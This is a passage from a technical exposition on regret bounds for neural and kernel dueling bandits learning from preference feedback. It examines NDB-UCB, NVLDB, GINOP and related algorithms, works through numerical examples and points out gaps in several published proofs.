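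$$z(x,x')=\frac{g(x;\theta_0)-g(x';\theta_0)}{\sqrt m},\qquad V_t=\frac\lambda\kappa I+\sum_{s<t}z_sz_s^\top,\qquad w_t(x,x')=\|z(x,x')\|_{V_t^{-1}},$$

where $z_s$ is the contrast between the two options shown in round $s$. The width $w_t$ is small if past duels compared options that differed in similar ways.

NDB-UCB first takes the option with the highest predicted reward, the leader $x_{t,1}$. The second option, the challenger, maximizes $h(x;\theta_t)+\alpha_T\,w_t(x,x_{t,1})$, where $\alpha_T$ is a multiplier that comes from the confidence theorem. Suppose that the network currently ranks B first among the five answers from the earlier example:

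| Answer | True reward | Predicted reward | Bonus against B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| D | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| E | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The learner shows B and A. It scores only $N-1$ challengers, whereas searching all pairs of $N$ options would take about $N^2/2$ scores.

The leader has no bonus against itself, so the learner duels the leader with itself if no other option's bonus makes up for that option's lower prediction. The learner gains no information from such a round, and Verma and colleagues leave these rounds out of the training data. Under NDB-UCB a self-duel is harmless because, if the confidence widths are correct, it happens only when the leader is the best option, up to the network's approximation error.

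NDB-TS picks the same leader, then draws a reward difference for every option from a Gaussian with mean $h(x;\theta_t)-h(x_{t,1};\theta_t)$ and standard deviation $\alpha_T\,w_t(x,x_{t,1})$. The option with the highest draw becomes the challenger. The leader's own draw is always zero, so another option can become the challenger only if its draw is positive, and no other option has a positive mean. With the numbers in the table and independent draws, NDB-TS would compare B with itself about 46% of the time, although A is better.

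### The three theorems

The theorems assume that $|f(x)|\le1$, that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix $\mathbf H$ is positive, that the inputs are duplicated vectors of length 1, and that $\lambda>\kappa$. They also need an extremely wide network, with $m$ growing at least as fast as $T^{14}$. As before, $S$ is at least $\sqrt{2\,\mathbf f^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf f}$ and $L$ is the number of layers. Write $\tilde d_{\text{pair}}$ for the effective dimension of the contrasts, which a later subsection defines, and let

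$$\alpha_T=\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\tilde d_{\text{pair}}+2\log(1/\delta)}+S\sqrt{\frac\lambda\kappa}+1 .$$

Theorem 1 is the confidence bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round and for every pair of available options,

$$\big|[f(x)-f(x')]-[h(x;\theta_t)-h(x';\theta_t)]\big|\le\alpha_T\,w_t(x,x')+2\epsilon_{m,t},$$

where $\epsilon_{m,t}=C\,m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log m}\,L^3(t/\lambda)^{4/3}$ and $C$ is a constant. The theorem bounds only errors in reward differences. Since duels do not reveal the overall level of the rewards, bounding the error of a single predicted reward would require a convention that fixes the zero point.

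Theorem 2 bounds the average regret of NDB-UCB, and therefore also its weak regret. If $c_0\ge1$ is an upper limit on $\|z(x,x')\|^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T\le\tfrac32\,\alpha_T\sqrt{2c_0\,\tilde d_{\text{pair}}\,T}+1 .$$

Up to logarithms this is of order $\big(\sqrt{\tilde d_{\text{pair}}}/\kappa+S\sqrt{\lambda/\kappa}\big)\sqrt{\tilde d_{\text{pair}}T}$, or $\tilde d_{\text{pair}}\sqrt T/\kappa$ if the kernel norm is small.

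Theorem 3 gives the same order for NDB-TS. Its proof reuses the saturated options from the analysis of Zhang and colleagues, with reward differences from the leader in place of rewards. The constants are much worse. Where NDB-UCB has $3/2$, the argument for NDB-TS gives about $222\,(1+\sqrt{2\log(NT^2)})$, which is roughly a thousand times larger for 5 options and 10,000 rounds. (The published proof has 12 instead of 222 because one line drops a factor of $4e\sqrt\pi\approx19$. The order is unaffected.)

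Verma and colleagues also cover the case where a user sees one option and accepts or rejects it, as with a click on a recommendation. The probability of acceptance is $\sigma(f(x))$, so the gradient at one option replaces the contrast between two, and regret measures lost acceptance probability rather than lost reward. Here the data do determine the level of the reward, because a reward of zero means an acceptance rate of one half.

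### A confidence width without a formula for the estimate

In the linear case, the estimate was $V_t^{-1}\sum_s y_sx_s$, and substituting the noisy rewards into that formula led to the confidence bound. The minimizer of the cross-entropy loss has no such closed-form formula, so Verma and colleagues instead use the condition that the gradient of the loss is zero at the trained weights.

The argument is easiest to follow for a network that is exactly linear in its weights. Write $\psi=\sqrt m(\theta-\theta_0)$, so that the predicted reward difference in duel $s$ is $z_s^\top\psi$. Let $\hat\psi$ be the trained parameter and $\psi_*$ the one that reproduces the true rewards on all the inputs the learner will meet, as in the NeuralUCB proof. Setting the gradient to zero gives

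$$\sum_{s<t}\big(\sigma(z_s^\top\hat\psi)-y_s\big)z_s+\lambda\hat\psi=0 .$$

Each outcome $y_s$ is its true probability $\sigma(z_s^\top\psi_*)$ plus a noise term $\eta_s$ with mean zero. Substituting this and subtracting $\lambda\psi_*$ from both sides yields

$$\sum_{s<t}\big(\sigma(z_s^\top\hat\psi)-\sigma(z_s^\top\psi_*)\big)z_s+\lambda(\hat\psi-\psi_*)=\sum_{s<t}\eta_sz_s-\lambda\psi_* .$$

The mean value theorem turns each difference of sigmoids into a slope times $z_s^\top(\hat\psi-\psi_*)$. If every slope is at least $\kappa$, the left-hand side is a matrix at least as large as $\kappa V_t$, multiplied by the error $\hat\psi-\psi_*$. Taking the inner product of both sides with the error and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

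$$\|\hat\psi-\psi_*\|_{V_t}\le\frac1\kappa\Big\|\sum_{s<t}\eta_sz_s\Big\|_{V_t^{-1}}+S\sqrt{\frac\lambda\kappa}.$$

The factor $1/\kappa$ appears because, where the sigmoid is flat, a small error in a probability can correspond to a large error in a reward difference. The noise is at most 1 in absolute value, so the theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bounds the noise term by $\sqrt{\tilde d_{\text{pair}}+2\log(1/\delta)}$. Multiplying the whole bound by $w_t(x,x')$ gives Theorem 1 for the linear model.

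A real network adds two errors. First, its gradients at $\theta_t$ differ from those at $\theta_0$, which disturbs the zero-gradient condition. The width condition makes this error small enough for the final $+1$ in $\alpha_T$ to cover it. Second, the network's output differs from the linear prediction, and the term $2\epsilon_{m,t}$ covers this difference.

Two steps need more than the stated assumptions. One uses the zero-gradient condition, which holds only if training has fully converged, but gradient descent stops after finitely many steps. Unlike NeuralUCB's bound, this one has no term for stopping early.

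The other gap concerns $\kappa$, which Verma and colleagues define as the smallest slope over the true reward differences. The proof uses the mean value theorem, which gives the slope at a point between the true difference and the predicted one, and the prediction can fall outside the true range. Suppose A, with a reward of 1, beats E, with a reward of −1, in 20 duels out of 20, which happens about 8% of the time. With $\lambda=1$ and a contrast of length 1, the fitted difference is 2.13 and the slope there is 0.095, below the $\kappa$ of 0.105. The violation is slight here, but the proof does not bound how large it can be. Restricting the fit to functions whose rewards stay within the assumed range would close the gap.

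### Why one bonus covers both options

Average regret counts the shortfall of both options, although only the challenger receives a bonus. Let $b=\alpha_Tw_t(x_{t,1},x_{t,2})$ be the bonus of the chosen pair, write $h_t(x)$ for $h(x;\theta_t)$, and ignore the network error. The leader's shortfall satisfies

$$f(x_t^*)-f(x_{t,1})\le h_t(x_t^*)-h_t(x_{t,1})+\alpha_Tw_t(x_t^*,x_{t,1})\le h_t(x_{t,2})-h_t(x_{t,1})+b .$$

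The first inequality is Theorem 1, and the second holds because the challenger had the highest score. The leader has the highest prediction, so the right-hand side is at most $b$.

The challenger's shortfall is the leader's shortfall plus $f(x_{t,1})-f(x_{t,2})$, and Theorem 1 bounds this difference by $h_t(x_{t,1})-h_t(x_{t,2})+b$. Adding this to the bound on the leader's shortfall cancels the predictions, so the challenger's shortfall is at most $2b$. The two shortfalls together are at most $3b$, so the average regret is at most $\frac32b$. In the table, the regret of showing B and A is 0.2 and the bound is 1.05. The log-determinant argument bounds the sum of the squared widths by $2c_0\,\tilde d_{\text{pair}}$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives Theorem 2.

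### The price of a flat sigmoid

For the sigmoid, $\kappa=\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ at the largest reward difference $u$.

| Largest reward difference | Chance that the better option wins | $\kappa$ | $1/\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

A bound of the form $C\sqrt T/\kappa$ guarantees a given average loss per round only after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\kappa^2$. With everything else equal, moving from the first row to the second multiplies that number by about 5 million.

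Verma and colleagues assume $|f(x)|\le1$ "without loss of generality", which would keep every problem in the first row. Rescaling rewards is harmless when the learner observes them directly. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, however, the sigmoid is fixed, so dividing all rewards by 5 changes how often each option wins. The assumption therefore rules out any pair in which one option wins more than 88% of the time. A steeper sigmoid, $\sigma(5u)$, would allow such pairs while keeping $|f|\le1$, but its slope would fall to 0.00023 at the largest reward difference.

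### The pairwise effective dimension

The contrasts need their own effective dimension. Let $\mathbf H'$ be the sum of $zz^\top$ over all pairs of options in all rounds, including the pairs that the learner never showed. Then

$$\tilde d_{\text{pair}}=\log\det\Big(I+\frac\kappa\lambda\mathbf H'\Big),$$

without the division by a logarithm that NeuralUCB's definition includes. With $N$ options per round there are $TN(N-1)/2$ contrasts but only $TN$ inputs. Verma and colleagues infer from the larger number of vectors that $\tilde d_{\text{pair}}$ exceeds the usual effective dimension, and they attribute the weaker regret bound partly to this.

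Counting vectors overstates the difference, because the contrasts within a round are highly redundant. If $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_N$ are the scaled gradients of one round's options, then

$$\sum_{i<j}(\phi_i-\phi_j)(\phi_i-\phi_j)^\top=N\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top-\Big(\sum_i\phi_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i\phi_i\Big)^\top .$$

The subtracted matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so $\mathbf H'$ is at most $N$ times the matrix built from single options. The factor $\kappa$ counteracts this factor of $N$. When $N\kappa\le1$ (up to nine options for $\kappa=0.105$), $\tilde d_{\text{pair}}$ cannot exceed the ordinary log-determinant at the same $\lambda$. With more options, it can exceed it by at most $\log(N\kappa)$ for each direction in the data, or about 2.4 for 100 options.

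Suppose the same five options appear in each of 1,000 rounds, their scaled gradients are perpendicular with length 1, $\lambda=1$, and $\kappa=0.105$. The ordinary log-determinant is 34.5 and the pairwise one is 25.1. The pairwise matrix covers four directions instead of five because no duel can detect an equal shift in all five rewards. The 1,000 duels the learner actually holds have a log-determinant of at most 15.9, so including the pairs it never showed also loosens the bound. For small sets of options, then, the bound is weaker because of the factor $1/\kappa$, not the number of pairs.

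### Last-layer exploration from duels

NDB-UCB has the same computational problem as NeuralUCB because its matrix $V_t$ has one row for every weight in the network. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) applies last-layer exploration to duels. Its algorithm, NVLDB, assumes that the true reward is $\theta_*^\top\phi_*(x)$ for some unknown map $\phi_*$ to $d$ features. It trains a network of the form $\theta^\top\phi(x;W)$ and builds a $d\times d$ matrix from differences in the last hidden layer's features.

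NVLDB also weights the duels. It estimates the probability $\hat p_i$ that the first option wins duel $i$ and divides that duel's loss and its contribution to the matrix by the estimated variance $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$. A floor on the variance keeps the weights bounded. Without it, a duel with an estimated gap of 10 would count about 5,500 times as much as one with an estimated gap of 0.

Oh and colleagues motivate the weights by the fact that close duels produce the noisiest outcomes. In a logistic model, however, close duels are also the most informative about the reward gap, because a comparison's Fisher information (how precisely it determines the gap) equals the variance of its outcome. Ordinary maximum likelihood already accounts for this. If the features are fixed and the model is correct, extra weights make the estimate less precise in large samples, so they are useful for obtaining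 the variance-dependent bound, not for improving estimation.

The learner can choose its pair in three ways, each with an optimistic and a Thompson sampling version. It can use the leader-and-challenger rule. It can pick the pair with the highest sum of predicted rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between those rewards. Or it can keep every option that could still be the best and choose the two whose difference in reward is most uncertain.

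If the hidden-layer weights were known, the linear theory would apply directly. Xu and colleagues handled trained hidden layers for numerical rewards, but their proof relied on the least-squares formula to show that the output weights stay bounded over time. Oh and colleagues replace the formula with a bootstrap argument that repeatedly tightens a rough bound on these weights. Their proof requires a network width of order $T^6$ instead of $T^{14}$. NVLDB also penalizes the distance of the output weights from random starting values rather than from zero. This avoids the initialization flaw in Neural-LinUCB, because nonzero output weights let gradient descent change the hidden layers even if every feature starts at zero.

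The abstract states the regret bound, up to logarithms, as

$$d\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T\sigma_t^2}+\sqrt{dT},$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the outcome in round $t$. The introduction instead gives $d\sqrt T$ as the second term. With that version, knowing the variances could not improve the rate, because $\sigma_t^2$ never exceeds $1/4$ and the first term is therefore at most half the second.

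Even the stronger version gives no better rate when the learner succeeds. The gap between the two options shown is at most twice the round's average regret. As regret per round goes to zero, nearly all the learner's duels are therefore near-ties, where the variance is close to its maximum of $1/4$. The sum of the variances then approaches $T/4$, and the bound returns to order $d\sqrt T$. Low variance helps in a problem with numerical rewards because the noise may be small at the best option, but under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, two equally good options each win with probability $1/2$, which always gives the maximum variance.

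### Duels with a fixed kernel

If the learner chooses a kernel in advance, it can skip the network and its width conditions. If $\phi$ is the feature map of the chosen kernel $k$, the dueling kernel compares a pair of options $(u,u')$ with another pair $(v,v')$ through their feature differences:

$$k_{\text{duel}}=\big\langle\phi(u)-\phi(u'),\ \phi(v)-\phi(v')\big\rangle .$$

Multiplying this out leaves only four values of $k$, so the learner never has to compute the features. If $k$ is the tangent kernel at the starting weights, $k_{\text{duel}}$ is exactly the inner product of two contrasts $z$. NDB-UCB is therefore a kernel dueling method that uses the tangent kernel and approximates the kernel fit with a network.

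*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) compares the regret of three kernel algorithms in terms of the information gain $\gamma_T$. POP-BO, from *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), keeps one option from the previous round and picks the other optimistically. Its regret is of order $(\gamma_TT)^{3/4}$. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) treats the choice of a pair as a game between a leader and a follower. Its algorithm, MaxMinLCB, lowers the exponent on $T$ from $3/4$ to $1/2$, but its regret bound has a factor of $1/\kappa^2$. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal and colleagues, 2025) removes that factor with MR-LPF, an algorithm that works in phases.

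All three need a reward with bounded norm under a kernel chosen before seeing the data. NDB-UCB also needs a bounded norm, since its bound contains $S$, but the network architecture determines its kernel. At $\kappa=0.105$, the factor in the MaxMinLCB bound is about 91, compared with 9.5 in the NDB-UCB bound.

### Removing the curvature factor from the leading term

The fact that good learners end up comparing near-ties suggests that $1/\kappa$ should not multiply the whole regret bound. The sigmoid is flat only for lopsided duels, and a learner with low regret holds few of them. Ben Yahmed and colleagues turned this into a proof for general classes of reward functions. (They define $\kappa$ as the reciprocal of the constant used here, so it appears in their formulas as a factor rather than a divisor.)

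Their algorithm, GINOP, starts from a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate reward functions that contains the true one. Every candidate has rewards within a known range, so the predicted differences cannot leave it, as they can in the NDB-UCB proof. After each round GINOP finds the candidate $\hat f_t$ with the lowest log-loss on past duels and keeps all candidates whose loss is almost as low. The uncertainty $\omega_t(x,x')$ is the largest disagreement among the remaining candidates about the reward difference between $x$ and $x'$. The learner then shows the pair that maximizes

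$$\hat f_t(x)+\hat f_t(x')+\omega_t(x,x').$$

This rule chooses both options at once. The round's average regret $r_t$ is at most $\omega_t(x_t,x_t')$, which follows from comparing the chosen pair with the pairs formed by replacing $x_t$ or $x_t'$ with the best option.

To remove $\kappa$, the proof weights each round's uncertainty by the slope of the sigmoid at that round's true reward difference. The slope at a tie is $1/4$, and it changes slowly, so

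$$\tfrac14\le\dot\sigma_t+\tfrac12r_t,$$

where $\dot\sigma_t$ is the slope in round $t$. A round with a flat slope must therefore have large regret. Inserting this inequality into the sum of the uncertainties and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$R_T\le a+b\sqrt{R_T},\qquad a=2\sum_t\sqrt{\dot\sigma_t}\,\omega_t,\qquad b=\sqrt{2\sum_t\omega_t^2},$$

and hence $R_T\le2a+2b^2$. The slope-weighted sum $a$ grows as $\sqrt T$ without any factor of $1/\kappa$. The unweighted squares in $b^2$ do bring in $1/\kappa$, but they add up to only a logarithm of $T$ when the class is simple.

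Bounding $a$ requires a suitable measure of the class's complexity. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which, at each step, some candidate agrees with the truth on all the earlier queries but differs on the next. The usual version measures disagreement by squared error in the rewards, which suits numerical feedback. With duels, a candidate that predicts a reward difference of 11 when the truth is 10 is off by 1, but it takes about 60,000 duels to build up one unit of extra log-loss against it. The usual dimension repeatedly counts such duels as disagreements, so it grows with $1/\kappa$.

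Ben Yahmed and colleagues multiply the squared error by the slope at the true difference. The wrong prediction of 11 then scores about 0.00005 instead of 1, which reflects how little a duel reveals about that error. Bakhtiari and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed evaluating the dimension only on candidates close to the truth, which leaves an extra term for the rounds before the estimates get that close. Ben Yahmed and colleagues argue that this term can grow linearly in $T$.

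With $d_\sigma$ for the new dimension and $\mathcal N_T$ for the number of functions needed to approximate the class to within $1/T$, the regret of GINOP is, up to logarithms, of order

$$\sqrt{T\,d_\sigma\log\mathcal N_T}+\frac1\kappa\,d_\sigma^2\log\mathcal N_T .$$

For linear rewards with $d$ features, the bound becomes $d\sqrt T+d^3/\kappa$. The first term matches both the best rate for numerical rewards and the lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ for duels. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preference feedback is statistically as efficient as numerical rewards.

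That conclusion applies to very long runs, because the term $d^3/\kappa$ stays larger than $d\sqrt T$ until $T$ passes $d^4/\kappa^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that threshold is about 900,000 rounds with 10 features if reward differences reach 2, and about 5 trillion if they reach 10. The new bound improves on $d\sqrt T/\kappa$ much sooner, after about 10,000 rounds with 10 features.

With a kernel, both $d_\sigma$ and $\log\mathcal N_T$ are of the order of the information gain $\gamma_T$, so the bound becomes $\gamma_T\sqrt T+\gamma_T^3/\kappa$. If $\gamma_T$ grows faster than $T^{1/4}$, the second term eventually dominates, and if it grows faster than $T^{1/3}$, the bound is no longer sublinear. The proof also uses the information gain with a regularization of order $1/T^2$, far weaker than the constant $\lambda$ in the NDB-UCB bound. Weaker regularization lets more directions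 contribute to the information gain, and this effect is largest for kernels whose eigenvalues decay slowly.

| Algorithm | Reward model | Regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| NDB-UCB, NDB-TS | Wide network, small kernel norm | $\tilde d_{\text{pair}}\sqrt T/\kappa$ |
| NVLDB (abstract's version) | Network with $d$ last-layer features | $d\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}+\sqrt{dT}$ |
| POP-BO | Fixed kernel | $(\gamma_TT)^{3/4}$ |
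| MaxMinLCB | Fixed kernel | $\gamma_T\sqrt T/\kappa^2$ |
| GINOP | Fixed kernel | $\gamma_T\sqrt T+\gamma_T^3/\kappa$ |
| GINOP | Linear in $d$ known features | $d\sqrt T+d^3/\kappa$ |

Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP with a neural network and reported lower regret than NDB-UCB and NDB-TS, but they did not derive a bound for networks. Their general theorem would cover a class of networks that contains the true reward if someone could bound $d_\sigma$ and $\mathcal N_T$ for it. The kernel result already covers a kernel version of GINOP that uses the tangent kernel at the starting weights, if the reward's norm is bounded. Extending that result to a trained network would require the approximation steps from the NDB-UCB proof, with errors small enough that the new argument still holds.

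GINOP must also compute its uncertainty, $\omega_t$. With linear or kernel rewards, $\omega_t$ has a closed form up to constants, much like the usual confidence width. For a general class, the learner would have to search, for every possible pair of options, for the two candidates that fit the past duels well and disagree most about that pair. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient method for general classes to future work.

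## When the effective dimension makes the regret bound informative

The regret bounds for NeuralUCB and NDB-UCB are usually summarized as an effective dimension times $\sqrt T$. The effective dimension depends on every input the learner encounters, so it can grow with $T$. The bound is sublinear only if the effective dimension grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. If it grows faster, the bound eventually becomes weaker than the trivial one, which is $T$ for rewards between 0 and 1 and $2T$ for rewards between −1 and 1.

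### How fast the information gain grows

Suppose the inputs are vectors of length 1 with $d$ coordinates. (In this section $d$ counts the coordinates of an input, not the features of a linear model.) A kernel on this sphere has an infinite sequence of eigenvalues, and the rougher a pattern of rewards is, the smaller its eigenvalue. Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, worked out how fast these eigenvalues fall when the network's activation is $\max\{u,0\}^s$. The usual ReLU activation has $s=1$, and larger values of $s$ give smoother activations. The $i$-th eigenvalue falls as

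$$i^{-1/a},\qquad a=\frac{d-1}{d+2s-2}.$$

For $T$ inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the $i$-th eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is about $T\,i^{-1/a}$. Only eigenvalues above $\lambda$ add much to the log-determinant, and there are about $(T/\lambda)^a$ of them. Vakili and colleagues proved that evenly spread inputs are the worst case up to logarithmic factors, so the information gain $\gamma_T$ is at most of order $T^a$ up to the same factors. For ReLU networks, this bound is $T^{(d-1)/d}$.

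With $d=5$ and $T=10{,}000$ rounds, $\gamma_T$ is about $T^{0.8}\approx1{,}600$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The NeuralUCB bound, which has the form $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, is then about $T^{1.3}\approx158{,}000$, but regret can't exceed 10,000. The bound exceeds the maximum regret by a larger factor as $T$ grows. Even with $d=2$ the exponent is 1, so for ReLU networks this rate never yields a sublinear bound. Vakili and colleagues conclude that the bound is sublinear only if $s>d/2$.

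The same rate affects the fixed-kernel dueling algorithms if their kernel is the ReLU tangent kernel. The MaxMinLCB bound also contains $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, and the GINOP bound contains $\gamma_T^3$, which is $T^{2.4}$ for $d=5$.

### Saving a square root

One of the two factors of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ in the NeuralUCB bound comes from the multiplier on the confidence widths, which has to be large because the learner's choices depend on noise in earlier rewards. If the inputs were independent of the noise, the multiplier would not need to grow with $\gamma_T$. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022) prove this for wide networks in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, with a multiplier that depends on the reward's norm and the noise level.

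SupNeuralUCB, which Kassraie and Krause introduced in 2022, arranges the data so that this narrower width applies. It adapts an older method for linear bandits, SupLinUCB. The learner keeps about $\log T$ separate datasets, called levels, and in each round works through them in order:

1. At level $j$ it computes predictions and widths from that level's data alone.
2. If some remaining option has a width above $2^{-j}$, the learner shows it and stores the reward in level $j$.
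3. If all widths are below $2^{-j}$, it drops the options that are clearly worse than the best and moves to level $j+1$.
4. Once all widths are below $1/\sqrt T$, it shows the most promising option and stores nothing.

The decision to store a reward in level $j$ depends on the inputs and on rewards in lower levels, but not on other rewards in level $j$, so the inputs within a level are independent of the noise. The regret is of order $\sqrt{\gamma_TT}$, or $T^{0.9}\approx4{,}000$ in the example. Saha and Gopalan's $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ bound is a similar improvement for duels with linear rewards.

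Salgia and colleagues extended the $\sqrt{\gamma_TT}$ rate to smoother activations, where the regret is of order $T^{(2d+2s-3)/(2d+4s-4)}$. As $s$ grows, the exponent approaches $1/2$. The table gives the values for $d=5$ and $T=10{,}000$, where the trivial bound is 10,000, again without constants or logarithms.

| Activation | Information gain | NeuralUCB form, $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ | SupNeuralUCB form, $\sqrt{\gamma_TT}$ |
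|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $s=1$ | 1,600 | 158,000 | 4,000 |
| $s=2$ | 190 | 19,300 | 1,400 |
| $s=3$ | 60 | 6,000 | 770 |

The drawback of smoother activations is that the reward must also be smoother to have a bounded norm. It needs roughly $s+d/2$ square-integrable derivatives. With $d=5$, that is about three for a ReLU network and about five for $s=3$. A reward that changes abruptly, for example when an answer contains a factual error, would have a very large norm. Vakili and colleagues also warn that for $s>1$ the constants in their eigenvalue rates grow exponentially with depth.

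Training only the last layer, with the hidden layers fixed at their random starting weights, has a similar effect. It lowers the information gain to $T^{(d-1)/(d+2s)}$, which for ReLU is the rate in the $s=2$ row, and it also shrinks the set of reward functions with bounded norm.

None of this helps much with long inputs. For 768 coordinates, a common size for text embeddings, the SupNeuralUCB form with ReLU gives about 9,940 out of 10,000. The separate levels also have a practical drawback, since the learner ignores most of its data at each step and keeps trying uncertain options. Salgia and colleagues report that such methods explore too much in experiments. They propose NeuralGCB, which limits exploration by using lower as well as upper confidence bounds, and found that it outperformed NeuralUCB, Neural Thompson Sampling and SupNeuralUCB.

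### Letting the penalty grow

The condition $s>d/2$ assumes that $\lambda$ stays constant. Zhou and colleagues allow any $\lambda$ above a fixed minimum, and a remedy from the kernel literature is to raise it with $T$. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the number of eigenvalues that count, but it also increases the term $\sqrt\lambda\,S$ in the NeuralUCB bound, where $S$ is the bound on the reward's norm. If $S$ stays constant, setting $\lambda=T^{a/(1+a)}$ balances the two effects, and the bound becomes

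$$T^{\frac12+\frac{a}{1+a}} .$$

Since $a<1$, the exponent is always below 1, so NeuralUCB has a sublinear bound when the reward has bounded norm. For a ReLU network with $d=5$, the remedy sets $\lambda$ to about 60 at 10,000 rounds and lowers the bound from $T^{1.3}$ to $T^{0.944}\approx6{,}000$. With 768 coordinates the bound is barely sublinear, with an exponent of about 0.9997. The NDB-UCB bound has the same two terms, so the remedy also works there, although the factor $1/\kappa$ remains.

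### The lower bounds of Deb and colleagues

Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) proved in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* that the NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling regret bounds can be of order $T$ or larger in the worst case. They sometimes describe this as order-$T$ regret, but the proofs show only that the published upper bounds can be this large, and the algorithms may still learn quickly.

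Let $\mu_i$ and $u_i$ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of the $TN\times TN$ kernel matrix $\mathbf H$, and let $\mathbf f$ be the vector of true rewards. Without constants, the NeuralUCB bound is

$$B=\sqrt T\,\big(D+S\sqrt{\lambda D}\big),\qquad D=\sum_i\log\Big(1+\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad S^2\ge\sum_i\frac{(u_i^\top\mathbf f)^2}{\mu_i}.$$

A large eigenvalue increases $D$, and a small one increases $S$ unless the rewards have almost no component along its eigenvector. So if the rewards have a sizeable component along every eigenvector, the bound is large whatever the eigenvalues are.

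Suppose that every $|u_i^\top\mathbf f|$ is at least $\xi$, with $0<\xi\le1$, and write $y_i=\lambda/\mu_i$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$S\sqrt{\lambda D}\ \ge\ \xi\sum_i\sqrt{y_i\log(1+1/y_i)}\ \ge\ \xi\sum_iy_i\log(1+1/y_i),$$

where the second step holds because $y\log(1+1/y)$ never exceeds 1. Adding $D$ and using $\log(1+1/y)\ge1/(1+y)$ gives

$$B\ \ge\ \sqrt T\sum_i\frac{1+\xi y_i}{1+y_i}\ \ge\ \xi\,N\,T^{3/2}.$$

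Deb and colleagues use a looser inequality at the first step and obtain $\xi\sqrt N\,T$, which is already enough to make the bound linear.

Completing the proof requires a reward vector with a constant $\xi$, and the paper uses one at 45 degrees to every eigenvector. No such vector exists if there are more than two eigenvectors, because the squared cosines of a vector's angles to a full set of perpendicular directions add up to 1, and the squared cosine of 45 degrees is $1/2$. With 10,000 rounds and five options there are 50,000 eigenvectors, so a vector at equal angles to all of them would be at 89.7 degrees to each.

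The theorem still holds because its proof uses dot products rather than angles, as Deb and colleagues note in a remark. A vector of 50,000 rewards can have a length of up to 224, so its dot product with every eigenvector can be 1 even if it is at 89.7 degrees to each of them. For example, suppose the kernel matrix were diagonal, so that each eigenvector corresponded to a single input. Giving every input a reward of 1 would then make $\xi=1$. All the options would be equally good and every learner would have zero regret, but the bound would exceed $T$.

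The norm of these rewards grows with $T$. If the kernel value between an input and itself is $k$, then $S$ is at least $\xi\sqrt{TN/k}$. The theorem does not establish whether the bound is useful for rewards whose norm stays constant.

### The smallest eigenvalue

Another argument, which appears inside two of their proofs, applies to every reward function. The regret theorems assume that $\mathbf H$ is invertible, with all its eigenvalues at or above some floor $\lambda_0>0$. Each of the $TN$ eigenvalues then adds at least $\log(1+\lambda_0/\lambda)$ to the log-determinant, so

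$$D\ \ge\ TN\log\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda}\Big).$$

If $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda$ are constants, $D$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the NeuralUCB bound grows in proportion to $T^{3/2}$. With five options, $\lambda_0=0.01$ and $\lambda=1$, $D$ is at least 497 after 10,000 rounds, so $D\sqrt T$ is at least 49,700.

The earlier remedies do not help when the log-determinant is proportional to $T$. In that case, $\sqrt{\gamma_TT}$ is also proportional to $T$. Raising $\lambda$ does not reduce $\lambda D$, so the term $\sqrt T\,S\sqrt{\lambda D}$ stays at least proportional to $T$.

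The assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy together. A small effective dimension requires inputs that are nearly indistinguishable under the kernel, but the invertibility assumption requires them to be distinct enough to keep the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue well above zero.

### The same argument for duels

Deb and colleagues consider only numerical rewards, so the extension to duels below is not from their paper. It needs only one more step.

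Recall that the pairwise dimension is $\tilde d_{\text{pair}}=\log\det(I+\frac\kappa\lambda\mathbf H')$, where $\mathbf H'$ adds up $zz^\top$ over all pairs of options in all rounds. Put the scaled gradients of all $TN$ inputs into the columns of a matrix $\Phi$, so that $\Phi^\top\Phi=\mathbf H$ for a very wide network. Over all rounds, the earlier identity for the contrasts within one round becomes

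$$\mathbf H'=N\,\Phi P\Phi^\top,$$

where $P$ is the projection that subtracts each round's average gradient. It leaves $N-1$ directions per round, or $T(N-1)$ in total. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, so that $P=QQ^\top$. The determinant identity from the NeuralUCB proof then gives

$$\tilde d_{\text{pair}}=\log\det\Big(I+\frac{\kappa N}\lambda\,Q^\top\mathbf HQ\Big)\ \ge\ T(N-1)\log\Big(1+\frac{\kappa N\lambda_0}{\lambda}\Big),$$

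because restricting $\mathbf H$ to fewer directions cannot lower its smallest eigenvalue.

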